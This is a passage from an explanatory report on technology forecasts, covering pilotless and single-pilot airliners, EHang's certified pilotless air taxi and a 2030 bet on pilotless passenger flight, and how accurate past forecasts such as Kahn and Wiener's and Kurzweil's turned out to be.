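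Video games don't fit this explanation well, because they also give an immediate score but supplied three of the four early failures. Two of those forecasts had restrictions that removed much of a machine's advantage. One allowed only 20 minutes of practice on each Atari game, and the other required the program to play StarCraft from video of the screen. Angry Birds had no such limit, but laboratories had little reason to keep working on it, and Levermore could count only what they had shown in public. Essays are a different kind of exception. No program can reliably mark them, but models could learn from the enormous number that people had already written. Quick checking and plentiful examples together fit the record better than either does alone, and robots folding laundry had little of either.

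Rising investment may also help explain why milestones came early. In 2016 the median respondent thought that AI would have progressed 40% less over the previous decade with half the funding, and 50% less if computing costs had fallen much more slowly. If that was right, the huge rise in spending since then would have brought milestones forward. The surveys did not ask researchers how much spending they expected, so it is unclear how much of the error the increase explains. Spending also cannot explain the contrast between digital and physical tasks, since Cruise failed despite billions of dollars from General Motors.

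Success on a benchmark also doesn't show that a model can do the related job. A model can pass a medical exam without being able to do a doctor's work, which includes examining patients and taking responsibility for mistakes. The surveys asked only what was feasible, while the carmakers promised services and sales, and this difference accounts for some of the contrast between early AI and late cars. It cannot account for all of it, because the Riemann hypothesis was a real open problem rather than a benchmark, and folding laundry was late even though it needed only a demonstration.

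Mundie wins the 2030 bet only if a physical machine is in routine use, so the early results in coding and mathematics do little to improve his chances.

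## 2009 to 2026: fewer pilots in airliners and automatic flight in small aircraft

### Predictions about airliners

Since 2009, forecasters have predicted when airliners would fly without a pilot, and when a single pilot would fly them for at least part of the journey.

| Who, and when | What they predicted | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aeronautics professor on television, 2009 | Pilotless commercial planes "up and running within ten years" | 2019 | False |
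| James Albaugh, Boeing, 2011 | Pilotless airliners will come, "in freighters first" | None | Cannot fail |
| UBS, an investment bank, 2017 | Fully automated cargo planes and air taxis could appear | About 2025 | Arguable |
| UBS, 2017 | Full automation of airliners, but not before the 2040s | 2040s | Not yet due |
| Richard de Crespigny, Qantas captain, 2018 | Pilotless aircraft perhaps in production | 2040 | Not yet due |
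| Charles Toups, Boeing, 2018 | Passengers may accept single-pilot jets in a "couple of decades" | About 2038 | Not yet due |
| Airbus and Cathay Pacific, 2021 | One pilot at the controls during the cruise on some A350 flights | 2025 | False |

The two forecasts whose dates have clearly passed were both wrong. The first is known only from the memory of Patrick Smith, the pilot who writes Ask the Pilot. He called the prediction preposterous at the time, so he may not remember its wording fairly. The 2025 date for single-pilot cruise comes from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, and Cathay said then that it had not committed to being the first customer.

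UBS worded its prediction more carefully, writing that remotely controlled planes could, "technically speaking", appear by around 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Your airplane could soon be flying itself*. Such a hedged claim is hard to prove wrong. China approved a small air taxi with no pilot's seat in 2023, so UBS was arguably right about air taxis, but airlines still fly their freight jets with full crews.

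Several people in the industry thought the technology was nearly ready and that other obstacles would cause the delay. John Tracy, then Boeing's chief technology officer, said in about 2016 that "the toolkit is filled" and that certification, regulation and public perception remained (Uniting Aviation). A panel of aerospace executives and academics at MIT also thought social acceptance was a bigger hurdle than technology. One panelist, Jeff Katz of the travel company Orbitz, didn't expect pilotless airliners until his children's generation (Smithsonian magazine's *The Future of Air Travel, as Seen from MIT*). But certification is partly a technical problem, because a manufacturer has to prove that the aircraft is safe enough without a pilot.

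### The one-in-a-billion standard

Under American and European rules for large airliners, a catastrophic system failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, must be "extremely improbable". Regulators take this to mean a chance of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for each type of failure. The rules also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault.

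The number comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the risk:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

No manufacturer can prove this by test flying. The proof would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, by the same calculation that gave thirty million landings for the Trident. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the requirement.

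Today's airliners meet the standard with pilots on board. If an autopilot disconnects once in 100,000 hours, the failure is only a nuisance because two pilots can take over. Without them, it could be a catastrophe, and it would happen 10,000 times as often as the standard allows.

Software makes the calculation harder, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake. Developers of critical flight software therefore write detailed requirements, trace every piece of code back to one of them and test every decision the program can make. This method does not suit a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples, and nobody can trace any of those numbers to a requirement. A network might recognise every runway in its tests and then miss one under an unusual pattern of snow.

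A pilot on the ground can help only while the data link works. If the link fails once in 1,000 flight hours, the aircraft must be able to finish the flight alone with at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, to keep the overall rate from such failures to one per billion flight hours. An aircraft that reliable would hardly need the pilot on the ground. Hackers could also attack the link. Joel Lachter, a computer scientist at NASA, considered cybersecurity the main issue even for single-pilot flight, because the automation or the ground staff would need authority to step in if the pilot collapsed.

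Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. They give no unit, but if they mean per flight hour, a lone pilot would be incapacitated a thousand times as often as the rules allow a catastrophe. An automatic backup would then have to save the aircraft in at least 999 of every 1,000 such emergencies. With two pilots, the chance of both being independently incapacitated in the same hour would be about one in a trillion.

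Unplanned events are the hardest to include in a calculation. Uniting Aviation cites NASA data showing a system malfunction on 20% of flights, while the MIT professor John Hansman gave the worldwide accident rate as 0.2 per million departures. These figures imply about a million malfunctions for every accident. Most malfunctions are minor, but crews must have kept some from becoming accidents, and nobody knows how many.

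One objection to the standard is that it is stricter for machines than for people. If the average flight lasts two hours, Hansman's figure is about one accident per ten million hours, and pilots' mistakes cause many of those accidents. An automatic system that caused a catastrophe once in 100 million hours would miss the standard by a factor of ten but could still make flying safer by preventing most of those mistakes. However, a manufacturer would have to show that its system prevents more accidents than pilots do, which would also take an enormous amount of flying because accidents are so rare.

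### One pilot during the cruise

Airbus and Dassault have aimed to let one pilot fly the cruise alone while another rests, a more modest goal than a pilotless airliner. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long-haul flights carry three or four so that they can take turns resting. If the cruise needed only one pilot at the controls, an airline might send two pilots on a flight that now needs three.

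The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea, which it calls extended minimum-crew operations. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre surveyed pilots, reviewed earlier research and ran two sets of simulator trials. In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that one pilot during cruise was as safe as two. Its concerns were incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, cross-checks and physiological needs.

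Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect a pilot's incapacitation as well as the pilot in the next seat can. In an old simulator study, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle case. A flight attendant who looked into the cockpit every 15 minutes could take much longer, and cargo flights have no flight attendants.

The lone pilot might also fall asleep. In one set of trials, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The other pilot can be woken to help, but a person's thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

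A lone pilot would also have no one to catch their mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned. The researchers found no equipment or procedure that could fully replace this kind of check. They also noted that the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits to the toilet.

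Some of the evidence was more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal flight, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Pilots also already fly alone while a colleague naps in the seat, which European guidance allows for up to 45 minutes. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the planned new systems, so the study could not estimate how well they would work. The study shows that the case for single-pilot cruise is unproven, but it does not show that single-pilot cruise is dangerous.

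EASA proposed to develop a "Smart Cockpit" for ordinary two-pilot flights first. It would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and health, and guard against security threats. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* adds automatic safety backups to the list. EASA will consider having fewer pilots only if the equipment proves useful with both present. Airbus will probably continue its research during the pause, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). But the equipment needs development, certification and then years in service, so single-pilot cruise is very unlikely by 2030.

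It may not save much money either. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to do so.

### Pilots, manufacturers and passengers

Pilots' unions oppose any reduction in the number of pilots in airliners. Ambrosi is president of the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 78,000 pilots in the United States and Canada. In *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you* (2024), Ambrosi argues that technology fails and hackers can attack it, while two pilots can share the work of an emergency. In 2023 the crew of a FedEx cargo jet avoided hitting a Southwest airliner in thick fog at Austin. In 2024 two pilots landed an Alaska Airlines jet after a panel blew out of its side.

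Both incidents show what a second pilot contributes, but the FedEx jet was about to land and the Alaska jet was still climbing. Airbus's plan would have had two pilots at the controls at those times. They are therefore much better evidence against flying with one pilot from start to finish than against single-pilot cruise. Even Smith, who ridicules forecasts of pilotless airliners, wrote in 2023 that he was open to discussing one pilot in the cockpit during a long cruise.

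IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, went further than EASA in a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization. It doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. If that is right, no equipment Airbus developed would make the idea acceptable, whereas EASA's conclusion could change with new evidence.

The manufacturers reply that the aircraft would do more of the work, and propose systems that monitor the pilot and keep the aircraft stable if the pilot collapses. Rutten and colleagues assumed that such an aircraft would also avoid collisions and begin an emergency descent by itself. Supporters of single-pilot flight have also suggested putting the second pilot on the ground. France's Air and Space Academy estimated that one such pilot could look after up to five flights, and a NASA concept allowed for up to 12. Airline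 crews who tried single-pilot flying in NASA's simulators did not want to fly alone, but a NASA psychologist thought they believed it would probably work with help from the ground.

Airlines saved money decades ago by removing the third crew member from the cockpit, and Stephen Rice of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University said that they liked the idea of a single pilot for the same reason. The earlier change is an imperfect precedent, because it still left two pilots who could check each other's actions.

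Both sides have money at stake. UBS estimated that pilotless flight could save the industry up to $35 billion a year, including more than $26 billion on employing and training pilots. Unions also have reason to suspect that single-pilot flight would be only a step towards pilotless flight. Paul Eremenko, then Airbus's chief technology officer, said that many of the technologies for single-pilot flight had "put us on the path towards unpiloted operation".

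Most passengers say they want pilots on board. In UBS's 2017 survey of 8,000 people, 17% said they would probably take a pilotless flight and 54% said they would not, even if the ticket was cheaper. Americans were more willing (27%) than people in Britain, France and Germany (15%). In a survey commissioned by Ambrosi's union, nearly 80% of American adults said that remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. The International Transport Workers' Federation found that 76% of its respondents would not feel comfortable without a pilot on board. The last two organisations wanted such results, but UBS, which was promoting the savings, also found that most people were opposed.

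These surveys are poor guides to what people would do if pilotless airliners had a good record and cheap tickets. In 2015 UBS found that only 30% of people would be likely to ride in a self-driving car, but Waymo's taxis have since attracted plenty of passengers. An airline also does not need to persuade most people, since 17% of passengers could fill many planes. Public opposition will probably matter more by influencing politicians and regulators than by reducing ticket sales.

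### What automatic systems can do

Engineers have meanwhile automated more of the flight itself, mostly in small aircraft. The table shows how far each system has come.

| System | What it does | Who is on board | Stage reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus trials, 2020 | Taxi, take-off and landing of an A350 | Test pilots | Demonstration |
| Garmin Autoland | Emergency landing of small aircraft | Pilot, who may be incapacitated | Approved and in use |
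| Merlin Pilot | Whole flight, including radio calls | Safety pilot in tests | Demonstration, with certification under way |
| Reliable Robotics' Cessna Caravan | Whole flight, supervised remotely | Nobody, on one flight in 2023 | Demonstration |
| Joby's Cessna Caravan | Whole flight, supervised remotely | Safety pilot | Demonstration |
| Embraer's automatic take-off | Part of an airliner's take-off | Two pilots | Regulatory approval in Brazil |

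In trials that Airbus completed in June 2020, an A350 found the runway with cameras and image-recognition software instead of the usual radio beams. Airbus made more than 500 flights, about 450 of them only to collect video for the software.

Garmin's Autoland system can replace the pilot completely, but only in an emergency. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, and it activates itself if the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, transmits its plan by radio, lands and stops the aircraft. The FAA first approved the system in 2020, and approved it for the Epic E1000 AX, a small turboprop, on 30 September 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland For Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*).

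Autoland first completed a landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado and landed near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and, according to the operator, stayed conscious but chose to leave the system in control. The landing showed that Autoland works outside a test, though the pilots could have intervened. Autoland also does not need to be as reliable as a system that flies every journey, because if it operates only when a lone pilot has collapsed, it can fail occasionally and still save most of the people who would otherwise have died.

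Small aircraft are also an easier place to start because the FAA has accepted a catastrophic failure rate of one in a million hours for the simplest single-engined planes, a thousand times the limit for airliners. The limit becomes stricter as aircraft get larger.

Merlin, an American company, is seeking approval under the small-aircraft rules for a system that flies from take-off to touchdown and interprets and answers spoken instructions from air traffic controllers. New Zealand's regulator has reviewed the software in stages, accepting the plans in 2023 and completing its review of the testing in August 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, the company and the regulator have also agreed on what evidence the machine-learning part will need. This is progress on the problem of learned software, but the agreement does not itself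 provide that evidence, and the system still needs final certification.

Reliable Robotics and Joby Aviation have both automated the Cessna Caravan, a single-engined plane that often carries freight. In August 2024, both companies flew daily supply missions in a US Air Force exercise, the Air Force Materiel Command reported. Reliable Robotics had already flown a Caravan with nobody on board in November 2023, for only about 12 minutes.

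Joby's aircraft made a far longer journey in September 2026, from California to the coast of North Carolina. *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (Joby Aviation, 2026) gives the distance as 3,199 miles, with "zero control inputs from its onboard safety pilot". *Look, Ma, no pilot* (Komando, 2026) wrongly reported that the aircraft had crossed the country with no pilot on board.

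The demonstration was still impressive. The aircraft taxied, took off, flew around thunderstorms and landed by itself, stopping at several airports on the way. A pilot on the ground, up to 2,323 miles away, was legally in command and spoke to air traffic control. The confusion may have come from Joby Aviation's announcement of the tour eight days earlier, *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), which mentions a monitoring pilot on board only "for select operations". A safety pilot was also on board for all of Joby's flights around Hawaii in 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*.

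Before the tour, Joby's Caravan had flown about 800 hours automatically. Even if the safety pilot had never needed to step in, those hours would show with 95% confidence only that a pilot is needed less than once in about 270 hours (800 / 3.0). The flights alone are far too few to justify removing the pilot from a plane full of passengers, though Joby will also rely on engineering analysis, and a Caravan does not have to meet the airliner standard.

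Embraer's automatic takeoff system is the only system in the table approved for use in an airliner. The pilots push the thrust levers forward and steer along the runway, while the software raises the nose at the right moment and controls the initial climb. In August, Ryan (2026) reported in *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification* that Brazil's regulator expected to approve it by October. On 30 November 2026, Embraer announced that the regulator had certified it for the E195-E2, a regional jet.

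Embraer designed the system to make take-offs more consistent, not to reduce the crew. Pilots raise the nose at slightly different speeds and rates, so airlines have to allow some extra runway. A more consistent take-off lets the aircraft carry more passengers or fuel from a short runway, such as the one at Key West in Florida. The American airline Avelo gave this as one of its reasons for ordering 50 of the jets (Ryan, 2026, *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*). The FAA has only proposed its own rules for the system, and Embraer has not said when an airline will first use it (Airways, *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*).

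By Embraer's account, no regulator had certified automatic take-off for a commercial aircraft before, 79 years after the C-54's flight.

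## 2023 to 2026: passenger aircraft with no pilot and the 2030 bet

### How the EH216-S flies

Airliners still carry two pilots, but in two Chinese cities people have been flying in an aircraft with no pilot. The Guangzhou company EHang makes the EH216-S, a battery-powered two-seater that takes off vertically. It has sixteen propellers on eight arms and can stay in the air if some fail. It can fly for up to 25 minutes and 30 kilometres, with a top speed of 130 kilometres an hour.

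The cabin has no flight controls. Staff set the route before departure, the aircraft follows it automatically, and a ground centre supervises over a 5G link. Moran (2026) explains in *The flying taxi has been “five years away”* that the flights on offer in Guangzhou and Hefei are very simple. The aircraft carries one passenger, hovers and circles inside a fixed zone, then lands on the pad it took off from. A good record on these flights is therefore weak evidence that the aircraft could cross a busy city.

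EHang has demonstrated longer trips, though not as a public service. In December 2025 one of its aircraft flew 22 kilometres over the sea from Hainan to the Chinese mainland in 18 minutes, and in 2026 the company began internal trials of a route between two points at its Guangzhou headquarters.

### The Chinese certificates

EHang needed four kinds of certificate from the Civil Aviation Administration of China, and had all of them within a year and a half:

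| Certificate | What it confirms | When EHang received it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The design meets the safety rules | October 2023 |
| Airworthiness | An individual aircraft matches the design | End of 2023, for the first aircraft |
| Production | The factory can build more of them to the same standard | 2024 |
| Operating | A company can run flights with them | March 2025 |

With the first two certificates, EHang flew officials and members of the public in Guangzhou and Hefei, Airport Technology reported. It began small-scale deliveries and priced the aircraft at $334,000, according to AIN's *EHang Prices Its Two-Seat Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft At $334,000* (2024). The operating certificates went to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and to Heyi Aviation, a joint venture with the city of Hefei that also calls itself Hey Airlines. BusinessAviation.aero's *Ehang receives Air Operator Certificates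 for its EH216-S* describes these certificates as the first approval of commercial operations for a pilotless passenger aircraft.

### Whether anyone has bought a ticket

In 2025 FLYING reported that paying customers in Guangzhou and Hefei could already buy tickets, perhaps on the natural assumption that a company with an operating certificate could sell them. In July 2026 Moran wrote that the flying taxi had "arrived in March" at a fare of 299 yuan, or about $41.

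Both reports were premature. On 12 March 2026, EHang (2026) said it expected to start selling sightseeing flights that month. Moran relied on this statement, but the launch did not happen. A reporter for China's National Business Daily visited the Hefei site in mid-July and found it still in trial operation. The public could book trial flights through an app, but the site did not have approval to sell tickets (吴, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*). In early September, *好评中国｜解锁 “空中的士”！合肥探索无人驾驶载人飞行器，开启低空载人新时代* (杨, 2026) still described the Hefei flights as a trial.

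On 25 August EHang withdrew its forecast of 600 million yuan in revenue for 2026 without replacing it. Revenue in the first half of the year had been 104 million yuan, 17% of the target. The chief executive, Huazhi Hu, blamed a major accident in late June involving a piloted light-sport aircraft made by another company. In a statement in Unmanned Airspace's *EHang Q2 2026 results* (2026), Hu said the accident had made regulators more cautious and slowed approvals in some regions. The Chinese financial news site Caixin (财新网) also reports, in *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026), that regulators had become more cautious about all low-altitude aviation since late June.

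The accident probably delayed approval, but EHang had already missed its March date three months earlier. One earlier difficulty was that no training standard existed for the ground crews of pilotless passenger aircraft. EHang was still working on one with the regulator in March, a year after the operators received their certificates.

### What the trial flights show

By September 2026 EHang had made more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026). If they all took place after the operating certificates were issued, that is about nine a day. This is already fairly regular for a sightseeing attraction, so the main thing missing is ticket sales.

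EHang often cites a larger figure of nearly 100,000 safe flights in 23 countries. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) attributes them all to the EH216-S, but Unmanned Airspace attributes them to the whole EH216 series, which includes freight and firefighting versions, so many of the flights may not have carried anyone.

Even 100,000 flights without a serious accident would show with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than once in about 33,000 flights (100,000 / 3.0). Airliners have a fatal accident about once in several million departures. The EH216-S could be much safer than its flight record can show, and its certification also relied on engineering analysis and tests. But a regulator worried about public reaction to a crash has good reason to move slowly.

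The delay is expensive for EHang. Its cash and investments fell from 1.13 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 930 million at the end of June 2026. At that rate, EHang would run out of money in the second half of 2028, before the bet's deadline, unless it cut costs or raised more. It sold 36 passenger-sized aircraft in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 52 a year earlier. In Hefei, it also depends on a city government that wants the service to succeed.

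The fares would bring in little at first. At 299 yuan a flight, an aircraft would need about 8,000 passengers to earn back its list price of 2.39 million yuan, before any spending on staff, batteries or maintenance. EHang thinks better battery cooling will let each aircraft make 12 to 15 flights a day. At that rate, earning back the list price would take about a year and a half to two years if every flight sold.

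### Thailand, Hong Kong and Vietnam

EHang could sell its first tickets outside China, and in 2026 Thailand looked closest to allowing it. EHang began trials in Bangkok in October 2025 under a "sandbox", which lets a regulator allow limited flights while it works out permanent rules. In March 2026 EHang was waiting for the Thai authority's final approval of a commercial licence, and in August it still aimed to get one by the end of the year. In September EHang, the authority and the Phuket government agreed to set up a working group on a service in Phuket, according to 证券时报's *亿航智能与泰国民航局、普吉府政府成立专项工作组 加速无人驾驶eVTOL商业落地*.

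In March EHang had also planned a commercial site near the venue of an international air mobility conference in Bangkok that December. EHang's technology was on display at the conference, but the company apparently had no licence when the event ended on 3 December. The United Nations' aviation agency presented a statement there calling for common standards for air taxis and drones. According to Xinhua's *Bangkok air mobility forum closes with global statement on air taxis, drones* (2026), the statement is not legally binding, so it does not bring a Thai service much closer.

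The EH216-S made its first public flights in Hong Kong from 28 to 30 August. 钛媒体's *亿航智能EH216-S完成香港公开首飞* reports that EHang is preparing a commercial service there with a subsidiary of a local bus group and the company that manages the Cyberport business park. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* (2026) calls the delay in China "indefinite" and describes the move into Vietnam as a way to work around it.

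EHang later agreed to work with Malaysia's regulator in October, met a Sri Lankan business group in November, and took part in an emergency-response demonstration in Spain on 3 December, according to 证券时报's *亿航EH216-S在西班牙利里亚完成应急响应飞行验证*. Such agreements make it more likely that some country will allow paid flights by 2030. But flights in 23 countries have not yet led to a public service in any of them, so another demonstration raises that chance only a little.

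### Wisk

The best-known American attempt is by Wisk, a California company owned by Boeing. Its sixth-generation air taxi is designed to carry four passengers and no pilot, while staff on the ground supervise several aircraft at once. Unlike the EH216-S, it has wings, which let it fly much farther on a charge. Wisk first flew it in December 2025, with nobody on board, in a short test of vertical take-off and hovering.

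Wisk has aimed to start carrying passengers by about the end of the decade. It would have to finish flight testing, get the aircraft certified and persuade the FAA to approve passenger flights without a pilot, all in about the time EHang took to get from a certified design to its present trials. A small delay would take Wisk past the bet's deadline.

Joby has flown an automated Cessna across the United States, but it chose the easier option of using a pilot for its air taxi, which also carries four passengers. Dubai hopes to open a service with the taxi to the public by the end of 2026. Because the taxi has a pilot, a successful service would not help Mundie win the bet.

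### Two readings of the bet

Mundie predicted in 2002 that passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030. This could refer only to scheduled airline flights, or more broadly to any regular flights with paying passengers.

| What Mundie needs | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft | An airliner or small scheduled plane certified to fly without a pilot: none exists | A certified pilotless air taxi: China has had one since 2023 |
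| Permission | Regulators let airlines carry passengers with no pilot on board | A regulator lets an operator sell tickets to the public |
| Regular use | Many passengers on ordinary routes | A lasting service that flies on most days |
| Position in December 2026 | No such service, and none close | Trial flights, but no public ticket sales |

Pilotless flight is very unlikely to meet the narrow reading by 2030. American rules give a manufacturer five years from its application to certify a new airliner, which is longer than the time left. An existing airliner would need new systems and a new safety case, and EASA has not yet accepted even flights with only one pilot at the controls during the cruise. Airlines would then have to buy or convert enough aircraft to make pilotless flights routine.

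A small plane might meet the narrow reading sooner than a Boeing or Airbus. Some airlines fly scheduled passengers in the Cessna Caravan, which Joby and Reliable Robotics have both automated. A commuter airline could meet that reading with a Caravan if a regulator certified one of their systems and let a remote pilot take charge. But both companies have worked mainly on freight and military flights, and Joby still had a safety pilot on board in September 2026. Regulators would probably want years of pilotless cargo flights before allowing passengers.

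The broad reading needs much less. China or Thailand would have to approve ticket sales, and the operator would have to keep flying. This will probably happen, since three years is a reasonable amount of time despite the present delay. EHang's vice president said in 2025 that a broader air taxi service was three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030.

Mundie could still lose on the broad reading because of the word "planes". The EH216-S has no wings, so strictly speaking it is not a plane. EHang's newer VT35 has wings and a planned range of about 200 kilometres, but it is still going through certification. A sightseeing loop also fits poorly with Mundie's argument, which was about automated airliners and air traffic control.

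The scale would also be tiny. EHang can build up to 1,000 aircraft a year. If 1,000 of them each made 15 flights every day with one passenger, they would carry about 5.5 million people a year, or roughly one for every thousand airline passengers. That may be too few for pilotless passenger flight to count as routine.

The narrow reading fits the bettors' arguments better, and on that reading Schmidt will almost certainly win. But he also claimed that no licensed carrier would be able to fly without a pilot by 2030. That claim has already failed unless "carrier" means only an airline, because Heyi holds an operating certificate and has been carrying people in a pilotless aircraft.

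### What forecasters expect

In November 2025, 87 Metaculus forecasters gave Mundie's side a 2.5% chance, with a range of 1% to 6%. EHang then missed a launch in March 2026 and regulation tightened, so recent events give little reason to raise the forecast. The Metaculus question closes on 1 January 2030, but Mundie has another twelve months if the bettors meant "by 2030" to include all of that year.

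Traders on a prediction market gave a 69% chance to at least one autonomous passenger flight before 2030. EHang's aircraft have already carried people with no pilot on board, but those flights may not qualify, because the market's terms refer to artificial intelligence flying "completely autonomously" and EHang's aircraft follow a set route under supervision from the ground.

The 2.5% forecast makes sense only if the judge would almost never count a service like EHang's. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody will be selling regular pilotless flights by the deadline. For Mundie's chance to be 2.5%, the judge would have to accept such a service less than 4% of the time, even if there were no chance of a service meeting the narrow reading. That seems slightly too low, because the question's term "commercial passengers" could include people on a sightseeing flight. If the judge had a one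 in ten chance of accepting the service, Mundie's chance would be 7%.

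## How often past technology forecasts came true

People who have scored lists of old technology forecasts report success rates from 3% to 94%. Some forecasters were better than others, but the scorers' rules affect the rates at least as much. Two scorers have given opposite verdicts on the same prediction.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts from the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation that Kahn had co-founded. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with experience in a range of sciences rate each forecast independently:

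1. A remarkable prediction that came true
2. A good prediction that came true
3. Not yet
4. Wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed, as Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. If one of the seven had been impressed enough to give it a 1, the forecast would have passed, even though that judge would have been no more certain that the innovation existed.

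Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected over 90 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought over 90 were likely. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because Kahn and Wiener would have accepted odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, on 25 other innovations that the book lists as "less likely", so they must have thought the main 100 were likelier than that.

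If they gave each of the 100 a 92.5% chance, their Brier score was

0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925² = 0.47,

which is almost twice the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Overconfidence is common, but this is an extreme case. When untrained people say they are 90% sure of an answer to a hard general knowledge question, they are right 70% to 80% of the time.

The result has other weaknesses. Nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. Some forecasts were also too vague to judge. The panel disagreed most about ones such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", and agreed most about specific ones such as satellite broadcasts to people's homes.

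Accuracy varied widely by field. The four best-rated forecasts were about cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers. The four worst-rated were about human hibernation (which appeared twice, for short and long periods), nuclear explosives for mining and other peaceful uses, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. The economist John Kay, reviewing the same list, noted that no artificial moons light cities and nobody lives in undersea colonies. Kay thought that someone extending the trends of 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

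Albright advised forecasters to look for technologies with a long, steady trend in which rising capability allows more complex uses and falling costs let more people contribute. In 1967, computing had such a trend, unlike hibernation.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil's forecasting record is disputed. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the mid to late 1990s, described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to claim 86% accuracy. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites another of his counts from the same book, in which he divided the paragraphs into predictions differently. That count had 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely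 correct and 13 essentially correct, for a combined 94%.

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within a year or a couple of years of its date. He uses his bet with Mitchell Kapor as an example. If a computer first passes the Turing test in 2033, four years late, Kapor will win, but Kurzweil thinks his own vision of the future will still have been essentially correct, because his critics say he is wrong by centuries.

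That is a fair reply to someone who thinks machines will never pass. It is also supported by the ratio of actual to predicted wait, which was only 1.15 (31 years instead of 27), far better than Simon and Newell's 4 for chess. But if a prediction included a date, missing that date means it failed. Sergey Brin's promise about driverless cars would also have come true if he had been allowed three more years. It is better to record how late a prediction was than to count it as correct.

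Kurzweil was also generous in marking some of his predictions "correct". His evidence that personal computers were "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", as he had predicted, included a jacket with 18 pockets for carrying gadgets.

### Outside scores for the same book

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sought a more independent assessment in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Of the marks given by nine volunteers, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In a separate group recruited through another website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

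Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, with 34 volunteers rating 105 statements about 2019. About a quarter of the ratings were true or weakly true, and half were plainly false. Predictions about virtual reality did especially badly. The volunteers unanimously rejected the claim that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

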